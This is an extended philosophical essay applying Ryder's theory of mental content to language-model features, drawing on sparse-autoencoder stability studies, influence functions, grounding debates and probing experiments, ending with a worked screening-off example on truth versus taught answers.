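Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be the right units for understanding a network (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*), but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ryder's rule would make such a neuron badly equivocal, or leave it without content, even if the model distinguishes them by using several neurons together.

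Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover what the model keeps apart. Let x be the model's activations for one token. The autoencoder first calculates a much longer list, f, and then uses it to rebuild the activations:

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here σ is a function that sets negative entries, and often all but the largest entries, to zero. The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry in f records how strongly one dictionary item is active. In the basic version, training minimises a loss with two parts:

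loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many items at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. (A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries.) For a report on a football match in Paris, the result might be two parts of a Paris direction plus one part of a football direction, with almost every other entry at zero.

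In practice, the Paris feature would often be an item in a dictionary that researchers trained after the model, rather than a ready-made part of the model. This matters for Ryder's theory because the feature then results from two learning processes. Next-token prediction shaped the model's activations, and the autoencoder then learned to describe those activations using few dictionary items at a time, without reference to what predicts what. Only the first process could make a source in the text the feature's template. If the dictionary items depend heavily on choices made in the second process, they are poor candidates for what next-token training tuned.

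#### Dictionary size

One choice researchers make is how many items a dictionary should have. Earlier researchers had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions like these by moving items between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2, an early language model. Of the 1,536 items in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Adding such items to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed altogether.

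Larger dictionaries can also fuse things that smaller ones separate. Six items are enough to describe every combination of three colours and three shapes, with a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary of nine items can give each combination its own item and use only one at a time, which lowers the penalty on S(f). To look for such fusions, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items. The second autoencoder had 2,304 items, with about four active at a time, and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. It broke an Einstein feature down into several items, including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people.

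A large dictionary for the football report might therefore contain a single item for Paris in football reports and another for Paris in guidebooks, and no item for Paris as such. If the model's own later layers respond to what the two have in common, the vehicle that training tuned is the common direction, whether or not any dictionary lists it. (Dictionaries also make characteristic errors, known as absorption and hedging, over features that occur together.)

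#### Random seeds

The random numbers an autoencoder starts from also affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in these numbers. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of their features, and two of about 32,000 for a much smaller Pythia model shared 42 per cent. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a plausible description of a feature does not guarantee that a second run would find it.

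Later results vary more. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, though broader clusters of meaning may be more stable. Very small dictionaries can be much more consistent. With a dictionary of only 15 features, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found a match for 93 per cent of them across five runs.

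*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results, from 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature from one run had, on average, about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another, but this chance varied widely between features. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of them. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and also required the parts of the autoencoder that detect a feature to match.

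Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features of each kind and measured the effect on GPT-2's next-token loss. Removing unstable features raised the loss only modestly, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they are active. Removing stable features raised it far more. Unstable features were also more often about surface details such as fragments of words. The stable features are therefore the better candidates for a theory that ties content to predictive success, and a second researcher would probably find them too.

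Together, the unstable features span a region of activation space that is much the same from run to run, although the individual directions differ, so they aren't simply noise. Suppose a model used two numbers to place cities on a map. One dictionary might describe the plane with directions for north and east, and another with directions for north-east and north-west. Both would reconstruct every position equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where they knew the true features. The autoencoders had trouble recovering individual features that lay in the same two-dimensional plane, but they did recover some of the structure those features shared. The researchers don't claim to have proved that this explains every case in GPT-2, but where it does, the tuned vehicle may be a whole region. This is less of a problem for the structural theories, because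 distances between points on the plane don't depend on which directions a dictionary uses.

As a control, they also trained the same kind of dictionary on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so none of its features has a source in Ryder's sense. An automatic method for describing features could still give them high scores, but hardly any of the features reappeared across seeds. Stability across seeds is therefore some evidence of whether training shaped a feature, but a convincing description alone is not.

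#### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of the variation is to be expected if a model has a fixed set of basic features. They hypothesise that every activation is a sum of a few such features, and prove that, if so, a small dictionary will recover the most common ones under certain conditions. Larger dictionaries should then keep these and add rarer ones. In their tests, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 items had matches in every larger size up to 131,000. When they trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, any two shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Some broad features disappeared as a dictionary grew and came back when it grew further.

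This is compatible with part of what Leask and colleagues found, since both results imply that small dictionaries are incomplete. The results differ on whether the items in a large dictionary are basic or composite. Peng and colleagues think the answer depends on choosing the right degree of sparsity. But they tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly for purposes such as search. Engineers commonly train these models to give related texts similar codes, an objective closer to SINBAD's than next-token prediction is. The atomic features might be a product of that training, so the same test on a plain language model would be more informative. Even a perfectly stable dictionary would identify only the vehicles, since the source of each item could still be a word, a belief or a city.

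### Recovering a feature's learning history

Applying Ryder's theory requires knowing which encounters helped a cell reach its present success. Nobody could collect that record for a brain, but developers of a language model can save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, throughout training and keep the texts in the order in which the model received them. The model's history is therefore available in principle, though difficult to interpret.

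#### Following features across checkpoints

Training a new dictionary on every checkpoint doesn't work well, because the features come in a different order each time and, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, matching them is error-prone when different seeds give partly different features. The alternative is a crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers several checkpoints. In the version that *Learning to Read Out* uses to study how the output layer develops, each feature keeps the same place in the dictionary but can have a different direction and strength at each checkpoint. A feature has emerged during training if its strength rises from near zero, and has decayed if its strength falls. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies the same idea to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints.

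A crosscoder can date a feature, but it can't say whether the loss was acting on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this with the gradient itself. They studied two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints, from the first training step to step 143,000, and chose 12 properties of text in advance, such as part of speech, type of named entity and how common a word is. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier or predictor that reads the property off the activations, and took the directions that the probe used. They then calculated what share of the gradient fell within those directions:

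share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the activations at one position, and Uᵀg is its part along the probe's directions. Both sums run over a sample of positions in Wikipedia text. Suppose the activation space has 2,048 axes and a probe uses 16 directions. Sixteen random directions would capture 1/128 of the gradient on average. If the probe's directions capture 1/16, that is eight times as much, or three doublings. Wang and colleagues then subtract the number of doublings for a probe trained on random labels, to remove the effect of memorising individual words. If that number is one, the property's final score is two.

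This quantity had its first clear peak before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For properties such as part of speech, the peak mostly came very early in training, between steps 64 and 1,000. Other properties had more than one such period. Word frequency had one early in training and another later. So the period that matters for a feature's content may be short or come in several parts, and we can't tell which from the finished model.

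The measure squares the gradient, so it doesn't distinguish a gradient that improves a feature from one that makes it worse. Ryder's rule needs this distinction to separate the cats from the stray dog. The measure also uses the loss on fresh text, so it doesn't show which training passages changed the feature.

#### Tracing features to training texts

Influence functions are a method for estimating how some quantity would change if one training text had more or less weight. Let θ be the model's parameters, f(θ) the quantity of interest, N the number of training texts and ℓᵢ the loss on text i. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the effect of removing the text is approximately:

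change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ points towards higher loss on the text. Training on the text pulled the parameters the opposite way, so removing the text lets them move back along ∇ℓᵢ. The gradient ∇f points towards higher f. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum, so H⁻¹ accounts for how much the other texts limit the parameters' movement.

A model with one parameter shows how approximate this is. Suppose the parameter is an estimate of the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number is half the squared error. The fitted value is 4, H is 1, and the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 will lower the estimate by 1.5, to 2.5, but the true average of the remaining numbers is 2. For large networks, researchers also have to approximate H⁻¹, and training doesn't stop exactly at a minimum. *Where's the Indirect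 Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets an influence score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would produce.

Most work of this kind traces a model's outputs to its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) is the closest to what Ryder's theory requires, because it estimates the influence of training samples on individual neurons, attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions) and sparse-autoencoder features. It also checks these estimates by removing or adding the relevant samples during pretraining. Such experiments are much better evidence about a feature's history than the estimates alone.

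The choice of f matters for Ryder's purposes. If f were how strongly the Paris feature responds, passages about Paris, Texas, might score highly because they helped to make the feature active on the word. A better choice, which nobody seems to have tried, is the feature's contribution to prediction, measured by the rise in loss when the feature is removed. A passage would then count towards the feature's content if removing the passage from the training data made the feature less useful, and as a stray influence if removing it made the feature more useful. This is a fairly direct translation of Ryder's rule that a cell represents whatever helped its dendrites to match.

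Researchers can also calculate ∇ℓᵢ for a text that the model never encountered, in which case the formula estimates what adding that text would do. To use influence scores as a record of the model's history, they have to restrict them to the actual training texts. Even then, the calculation starts from the finished parameters, so it may miss a passage that gave a feature its first faint correlation early in training and has had no detectable effect since. Combining influence scores with checkpoints would help, but would require repeating the calculation many times.

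The result would be a list of passages that made the Paris feature useful. Many would contain the word "Paris", most would come from writers with similar beliefs about the place, and nearly all would have been influenced in some way by the city itself. Ryder's theory must still provide a way to determine which of these common factors is the source.

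## Whether content reaches past the text to writers and the world

The passages that made a Paris feature useful share more than one possible source. In the sentence "the Louvre stands on the right bank of the Seine", English grammar explains why a noun follows the last "the". The writer's belief about the museum explains why that noun is "Seine" and not "Thames", and the writer has that belief because the river runs past the museum. These explanations are compatible, since the city affects the text by affecting what writers believe. Someone can accept all of them and still ask whether the feature represents patterns in the text, the writers' beliefs and aims, or the city.

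### The case for stopping at the text

The best argument for the text-only position is that training is a calculation on tokens. Suppose people who know Paris wrote one collection of text, and novelists who invented the city happened to write another that matches it token for token. If two models start with the same parameters and each trains on one of these collections, in the same order, every gradient will be the same, and so will the finished models. Whatever one model predicts correctly, the other predicts correctly by the same mechanism. The real city therefore seems to add nothing to the explanation of the first model's success.

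Theories that tie content to function also support the position. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and whether the model fulfils it depends only on which tokens come next. More text doesn't obviously help. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese only from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters, as would every entry in a longer dictionary.

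But the argument from matching texts would also imply that people's thoughts are about sensory stimulation and not about objects. Two people could receive the same stimulation all their lives, one from cats and the other from perfect robot copies, and they would learn the same things by the same mechanism. Few philosophers would conclude that the first person's thoughts are about stimulation and not about cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and does. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would have no more direct access to objects than a language model has. Its data would carry more information about the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

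A defender of the text-only position could reply that animals act in the world. Someone who is wrong about a cat may get scratched, but a language model that is wrong about Paris is not penalized if the writer made the same mistake. This difference matters for theories like Millikan's, on which a state's content depends on the benefits of using it. It matters less for Ryder's, on which success means accurate prediction and people can acquire representations just by observing.

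Under Ryder's theory, defenders of the text-only position must instead say what explains the correlations among tokens. They can do this for some correlations. The word after "an" begins with a vowel sound because of a convention of English, so a feature that tracks this pattern has a source in the language itself. But no convention of English links "Louvre" with "Seine". Saying that the two words tend to occur in the same passages only restates the correlation, just as saying that beaks usually go with feathers doesn't explain why they do.

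### Writers as the common source

The person who wrote the passage is a more promising source. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that when models predict text, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations affect their next predictions.

Andreas's picture of how text arises has two steps. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and then produces an utterance U:

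I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I)

The symbol ~ means that the item on the left is drawn from the distribution on the right. Neither formula includes the world, because the world affects the text only through the writer's beliefs. The model receives only U, but inferring what kind of writer produced the beginning of U would help it predict how U continues.

Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions (A), some believe a different set (B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, including contradictions. The three types are equally common, and each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict them. No article stated its author's type, but a linear classifier could identify it from the network's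 activations at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy.

That is probably close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is a whole proposition, an author who believes everything will draw the first five propositions from a single set one time in sixteen, and will then look more selective. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about one article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9 per cent.

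When Andreas also set the network's initial state to the average state for articles by A-type authors, the network generated A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. This state therefore affected the network's output, as well as containing information about authors.

On Ryder's theory, the source here is the author's type. Once the type is fixed, one proposition in an article gives no further information about the next. The facts about the encyclopedia's world can't be the source, because they are the same for every article and so can't explain why the articles differ. Andreas built the example so that authors would be the only source, but real texts also differ because they describe different things.

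His best real example is an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a recurrent network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they tested it on film reviews, the activity of a single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether the reviewer's rating was positive or negative, although the network had never received ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

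This result favours the reviewer's attitude over both alternatives as what the unit represents. People who review the same product often disagree, so the product's quality doesn't fully explain the tone of a review. The reviewer's attitude does, and it also explains the rating, a further sign of that attitude that lies outside the training text. Ryder similarly preferred a kind to its signs because the kind also accounts for signs the cell doesn't yet respond to. The unit might still represent positive wording, which usually accompanies a good rating. Sarcastic reviews would help to test this, because their wording is positive but the reviewer's attitude is not.

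If a state represents what a writer believes, it can be correct even when the belief is false. Andreas gives the example of a text whose author thinks rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text well, a model must predict what else such a person would believe. The model's state is accurate if the author thinks rutabagas are sentient, whether or not they are. For the same reason, Andreas thinks it makes no sense to attribute a belief about a disputed proposition to a model as a whole when it learned from writers who disagreed.

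### Reaching the world through feedback or through words

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models represent the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. The other four connect it only to more representations, whether those are sensory representations, other words, a conversation partner's understanding or the contents of a database. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what referential grounding would achieve if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Even if it isn't, referential grounding would matter to a theory of content because it would settle what makes an internal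 state correct.

On their view, a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gives it a suitable function. They think language models can meet the information requirement through testimony, much as Eliasmith thinks a listener is in causal contact with the moon rocks that someone else describes.

The history requirement is harder to meet, because the proximate function of predicting tokens concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for "ultimate functions", broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens. Their main example, which Williams also uses, is training on human ratings. This training can give a model the function of producing true statements, so that false output counts as misrepresentation.

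This argument has two difficulties. First, raters can reward only what they take to be true. If every rater shares a mistake about Paris, training will reinforce it, so the feedback is connected to the city through people's beliefs, as the original text was. Second, Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that training on human feedback mostly controls a model's output and doesn't significantly alter its internal representations. He cites earlier GPT models, which had similar abilities before developers added such training. That evidence is indirect, since similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar features. But if he is right, the feedback doesn't explain why a Paris feature has its present form, so Ryder's rule would give the feedback little or no role in determining the feature's content.

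A model trained only to predict text never received these ratings, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make much more tentative claims about such models. They suggest that a prompt can temporarily give a model a task in which success depends on the world, such as matching colour words to colour codes, and that pretraining alone might be enough in narrow domains such as games.

Othello-GPT is their clearest case for pretraining. Researchers trained this transformer only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and several studies indicate that it developed an internal representation of the board, which it uses to predict legal moves. This fits Ryder's theory well. Once the position and the player to move are fixed, the order of earlier moves makes no further difference to which moves are legal, so the board is a source that explains why past moves predict future ones. But a game record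 determines the position, so anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the text alone, whereas nobody can work out the layout of Paris from the rules of French or English.

A model's words, instead of its internal states, might also connect it to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model that outputs "Peano" thereby refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. They compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article that contained nothing else. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness, but the ants have said nothing.

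In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. They conclude, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. A model's training text has the same history, so the model's words may refer even though text is its only contact with the world.

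On this view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think membership might require an implicit intention to use words as other people do, and they leave open whether models can have one. They also describe an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so someone who doubts that models have intentions could accept this about him and still deny that models can refer to Peano.

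Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its features may not represent those same things. A name refers through a public practice of using it, but nobody uses a direction in activation space to communicate. Suppose many writers credited Peano with Gödel's work, and a model developed a feature linking Peano's name with "1931", "incompleteness" and "consistency". On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the name still refers to Peano. But most of these terms occur together because of Gödel's proof, so on Ryder's theory the feature might well represent Gödel. The model could then output a false sentence about Peano because of a feature that represents Gödel.

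### Does Ryder's argument favour the city?

Ryder's argument was about kinds and their signs. Nobody appears to have applied it to the chain from a city to a text, so what follows extends it.

Suppose a museum closes on Tuesdays. Nine in ten writers believe this, and the rest believe it closes on Mondays. A passage that mentions the closing day twice will give the same day both times. Within a passage, the writer's belief screens off this correlation, because once we know what the writer believes, the first mention gives us no more information about the second. The museum's real closing day doesn't screen it off, because even if we know the museum closes on Tuesdays, we can still infer from a first mention of Monday that the second will also be Monday.

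A feature also has to work on passages by different writers, and the agreement between writers needs another explanation. For example, two writers might separately visit many museums with different closing days. Each usually reports the closing day correctly, so they usually agree. Here the real closing day does screen off the correlation between their reports, as the city did for the early clue and the river.

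The result changes if both writers copied a guidebook that is occasionally wrong. They will agree about every museum, including those the guidebook gets wrong, so it is the guidebook that screens off the correlation.

Whether the common source lies in the world depends on how independent the writers were. Thousands of people have observed some facts about Paris for themselves, but nearly everyone who states certain other facts is repeating an encyclopedia. Most writers who mention the city's population, for example, took the figure from other texts, so a model that predicts it is relying mainly on writers repeating one another.

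Ryder's point about new signs seems to support the view that the feature represents the city. When fire destroyed the spire of Notre-Dame in 2019, writers in many languages began to associate the cathedral with flames and scaffolding. The fire explains why they all made the same change, since nothing in earlier writing about Paris would have led them to.

But the practice of writing about a city includes reporting its news, so a defender of the practice can say that it explains the new associations too. It also explains why only some facts made it into the text. Journalists covered the fire, while most repairs to the city's drains went unrecorded. A theorist who thinks the features represent the world could reply that eyes are selective too, since they miss most of what is true of a cat, yet nobody infers that visual states represent eyes. This is a fair reply to the point about selection.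 But an eye works in much the same way from one cat to the next, whereas writers differ in their opinions and aims, which produce correlations of their own, including shared mistakes.

A more difficult problem is that Ryder's argument could also support the text-only position, with a kind of text as the source. In his examples, birds are the kind that unites beaks and feathers, because these are parts of birds. Similarly, the words "Louvre" and "Seine" are parts of passages, so the kind that unites them might be passages about Paris. Such passages have a common origin in the way people write about the city, just as quarters have a common origin in the mint.

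A similar rival interpretation arises for animals. What seems to be an animal's representation of cats might instead represent the patterns of light that cats reflect, since those patterns also form a kind. But cats also explain meows and scratches, which patterns of light don't, so for a learner with several senses, only the cat explains all the signs. A model trained only on text receives every sign of Paris through text, so it lacks the kind of evidence that most clearly favours the cat over the light.

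Some text may give a feature a source in the world, beyond the writers. Suppose a web page prints the automatic log of a weather station in Paris next to comments from tourists, and high humidity readings predict complaints about wet shoes. Rain explains the match better than the writers' beliefs or a shared practice of writing about Paris, because the station has no beliefs and its log doesn't draw on the comments. If a feature came to help prediction because of many such pages, Ryder's argument would favour rain over anything in the text as the feature's source. The Paris feature probably owes more to journalists and guidebook writers who read one another. The argument supports a source for it beyond particular words and any one writer, but doesn't establish whether that source is the city or the shared practice of writing about it.

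This reasoning also leads to a disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière about models trained on images. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for captions, trained together so that each picture's code is similar to its own caption's code and unlike those of other captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this training grounds CLIP's states in the world, because it doesn't reward truth. On the extended version of Ryder's theory, CLIP is a better candidate for such grounding than a model trained only on text. Its two networks receive separate inputs, and a photograph of the Eiffel Tower matches its caption largely because of what was in front of the camera.

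### Locations and dates in a model's activations

Experiments on geography look like direct evidence for the world-directed position. Most of them use linear probes to read quantities such as latitude from a model's activations. Bastien Liétard and colleagues (2021) probed several language models for the coordinates of cities and for whether two countries share a border. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

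Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) extended this work to Llama 2 and Pythia models. They fitted linear probes to activations for the names of places and events, and found directions along which activity varied with location or date. According to Williams, a prompt that mentioned an event produced activity between the levels for earlier and later events.

These results show that information about places and dates is present, but they don't favour any of the three positions. The researchers fitted the probes to true coordinates, but educated writers mostly have accurate beliefs about where cities are, so coordinates taken from those beliefs would have given nearly the same probes. Word statistics could also supply much of the information, since people tend to mention neighbouring towns together.

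The intervention by Chen and colleagues made two models worse at naming a city's country, which adds evidence that models use such directions and don't merely contain the information. But the test sentences had the form "Tokyo is located in the country of", so a correct answer matched the facts, common knowledge and the usual wording. The experiment therefore doesn't help determine which of these the directions represent.

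Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) report a result that is harder to explain by familiar wording. They drew small grids out of text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired the position of a special character with a word such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then label positions and directions that the examples hadn't covered, even in worlds that the researchers had rotated. Memorised associations between direction words would help little in the rotated worlds, so the model must have used the spatial relations in the prompt. This slightly favours the world-directed position, but only for the grid, which was itself text. The experiment measured the model's answers and didn't identify an internal feature.

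### Human-like concepts from predicting words

The most extensive recent study compares models with people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". Before each question, the model received worked examples with other words. LLaMA3-70B, the largest model they describe in detail, gave the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

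Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model was just matching strings. In the prompt, they paired the description it would be asked about with a nonsense label. With no other examples, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. So the model wasn't simply copying the nearest match in its prompt. But this doesn't refute the text-only position, because a more general pattern in how descriptions go with words would also explain the change.

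They also measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of concepts. The pattern of similarities became more stable as the number of examples grew. The pattern after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. Across 67 models, those whose patterns were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This doesn't establish that any model succeeds because of the pattern, since larger models trained on more data may do better on both measures.

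The comparison with people used two sets of judgments. On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the model's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. For the other set, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's activations predicted their choice 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for the older method and 33.3 per cent for guessing. People don't always agree on this task, so no method could reach 100 per cent. Xu and colleagues also report a close match with human brain activity.

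The experiment supports the writer-centred position most directly of the three, because it compares the model with how people group things, and the people who write text group things in much the same way. This support is limited, since a match with people's judgments again shows only that the model contains information. The picture task gives the world-directed position some additional support, because people were responding to the objects' appearance, and a model that learned from text could partly predict their responses.

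Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without real-world grounding. This is right in the sense that the model never needed to see an object, but its states may still be about objects, because most of the people who wrote the text had seen them and their descriptions reflect it. A better test would use objects that look alike but that people write about in different ways. For example, a hockey puck looks like a tin of shoe polish, but writers usually mention it with sticks and ice. If the model had similar activations for the puck and the tin, that would suggest it has information about their appearance that ordinary word association doesn't supply.

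## What a feature represents when two sources occur together

Schoolbooks used to teach that the tongue has separate zones for sweet, sour, salty and bitter tastes, a false claim that many writers have repeated. Suppose a language model has a feature that is active on true statements and also on this one. The feature might represent truth, in which case its activation on the tongue claim is an error. But most of what schools teach is true, so the feature could instead represent what schools teach, and then the activation is correct.

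Truth and teaching are correlated sources, which means that they are distinct factors but occur together so often in training that predicting one is nearly the same as predicting the other. A theory of content could give any of five answers about what a feature represents in such a case. The table matches each answer to the theory that most naturally leads to it, although most of these theories could lead to a different answer if the details of the case changed.

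| What the feature represents | Is it wrong about the tongue? | Theory that leads to this verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | Buckner's, if further training would tune the feature to truth |
| What schools teach | No | Usher's and Eliasmith's, if the feature's activity depends more on teaching |
| Both, as if they were one | It is right about one source and wrong about the other | Ryder's, if each source explains part of the feature's success |
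| "True or taught" | No | Dretske's early theory, if only true or taught statements activated the feature in training |
| Nothing definite | The question has no answer | Structural theories, if the feature's links match both sources equally well |

Ryder uses "disjunctive" and "equivocal" for the same kind of cell, but the third and fourth rows differ in what they imply about error. If the content is "true or taught", the feature is correct about the tongue, but if the feature is equivocal, the model might wrongly predict that a physiologist would agree with the schoolbook.

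### Which source does the causal work?

Two sources can always occur together and still have different effects, as hearts and kidneys do. The philosopher Karen Neander uses this to answer Fodor's complaint that history can't settle whether a frog's response represents flies or dark moving dots if the frog's ancestors always met them together. She replies that evolution selected the response because of the property that caused the benefit. Usher objects that this argument rules out flies as well as dots, because the frog benefits from nutrients, and being a fly is as incidental to that benefit as being a dark moving dot.

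For a language model, the same reasoning suggests that a feature represents something close to the text, because a statement's truth affects the loss only if it affects what people write. On Ryder's theory, a feature instead represents what explains the correlation among its inputs, so its content doesn't have to depend on the benefit in this way.

A hidden difference between sources doesn't always make a state equivocal. Usher imagines that water in Europe and water in America differ in some elementary particle that has no effect on any of water's properties. He uses the case against theories that base content on history, since they seem to imply that Europeans and Americans mean different things by "water". Ryder could reply that the structure both kinds of water share explains why water is clear and dissolves salt, and the particle doesn't. A traveller who had drunk both could therefore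 have a single, unconfused representation of water. Truth and teaching differ from the two kinds of water because each can explain agreement between writers that the other can't.

### Two writers and a taught answer

No published work seems to apply a screening-off test to the content of language-model features, so the following example extends Ryder's theory. Two writers answer the same yes-or-no questions after learning the answers at school. Let T be the true answer, A the taught answer, and R₁ and R₂ the writers' reports. Each variable is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the two values are equally common. The taught answer is true for 90 per cent of questions. Each writer independently repeats the taught answer with probability 0.9.

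The correlation between two such variables is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they differ. It is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for truth and teaching, and also 0.8 for teaching and each report. The reports are linked only through the taught answer, so their correlation is:

corr(R₁, R₂) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Among questions where the taught answer is yes, each writer says yes nine times in ten, and learning what one of them said doesn't help to predict what the other said. The taught answer therefore screens off the correlation between their answers.

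If we instead look only at questions where the true answer is yes, the taught answer still varies, and the writers tend to go wrong together. Each report now averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the product of the two reports also averages 0.64. The remaining correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

(0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.2304 / 0.5904 ≈ 0.39

The taught answer therefore counts as the source under a strict test, which requires that holding the source fixed remove the whole correlation. A feature that helps predict what one writer says from what the other says would then represent what the school taught, and it would be correct about the tongue.

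#### Does truth explain part of the agreement?

Ryder doesn't impose this test. He says a cell represents whatever caused or explained its matching success, and truth seems to explain some of that success here. Of the covariance of 0.64, about 0.41 comes from the reports' shared dependence on truth, and 0.23 remains once we hold truth fixed. Schools presumably teach that Paris is in France because it is. On this looser notion of explanation, truth and teaching would both count as explanations, and the feature would be equivocal.

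Truth can help to explain the agreement that actually occurred among the writers, even if they would have agreed just as often had the school chosen its answers by tossing a coin. An objection based on the coin toss therefore fails for the same reason as Usher's similar objection that a cell could have tuned to another kind.

A better objection is that the looser notion doesn't limit how far back we can trace causes. If truth counts because it explains what the school teaches, then whatever made the answer true should count as well, and so should the causes of that. Ryder doesn't trace quarters back to the mint. A natural rule that gives this result is to stop at the nearest common cause that screens off the correlation. Under this rule, the feature represents the coin rather than the mint, and the taught answer rather than the truth. So truth shouldn't make the feature equivocal merely by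 being a cause of the teaching.

The case changes if truth also reaches the text by another route. Suppose some writers ignore the school and check each answer for themselves, and that they report the truth with a probability of 0.9. There are now three kinds of pair:

| Pair of writers | Correlation | With the taught answer fixed | With the truth fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pupils | 0.64 | 0 | 0.39 |
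| Two observers | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0 |
| A pupil and an observer | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

No single source explains all the correlations. If a model uses one feature to predict both pupils and observers, truth and teaching each explain some agreement that the other doesn't, so the feature's content seems equivocal.

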